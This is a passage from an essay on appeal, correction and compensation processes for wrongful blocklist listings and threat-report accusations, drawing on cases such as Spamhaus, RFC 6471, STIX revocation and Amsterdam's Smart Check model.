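Google's appeals process is quick, but Immich won its appeal and then had its site flagged again. Spamhaus deals with whoever can disconnect a spammer, so an innocent customer depends on the provider to get a listing removed. Automatic expiry helps owners who don't know they are listed. Charging for faster removal gives a list's operator a reason to add entries. RFC 6471, a 2012 guide to running email blocklists, advises against such fees and recommends keeping an audit trail and answering removal requests within two days, or seven at most.

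Criminals will appeal too, so a vendor that releases every disputed domain would help them. Requiring proof that the person appealing controls the domain filters out some false appeals. A reviewer other than the original analyst should then decide the appeal. If the deadline passes without a decision, the vendor could replace the block with a warning, unless it has direct evidence of harm, such as stolen data arriving at the site.

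The correction then has to reach everyone who received the accusation, which requires a list of recipients. STIX lets a sender mark an entry as revoked, so a vendor can send a withdrawal through the same feed as the original. The vendor can also ask recipients to confirm removal and to pass the withdrawal on. A notice on a web page does not correct copies of the accusation held elsewhere, as MeetingTV found. Even Amsterdam's public register still contains the claim that Smart Check judges applications better than staff, under the heading of a model long out of use.

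Having to pay compensation gives an institution a reason to audit and undo accusations quickly. Britain's tax authority required people to show loss or distress to be compensated. A fixed daily payment for a wrongly stopped benefit would also reach people who can't show either. For threat reports, payments for every mistake might make researchers too cautious about naming real attackers. A vendor could instead pay only for losses that occur after it has received good evidence of an error and failed to correct it, so an honest first mistake would require only a correction.
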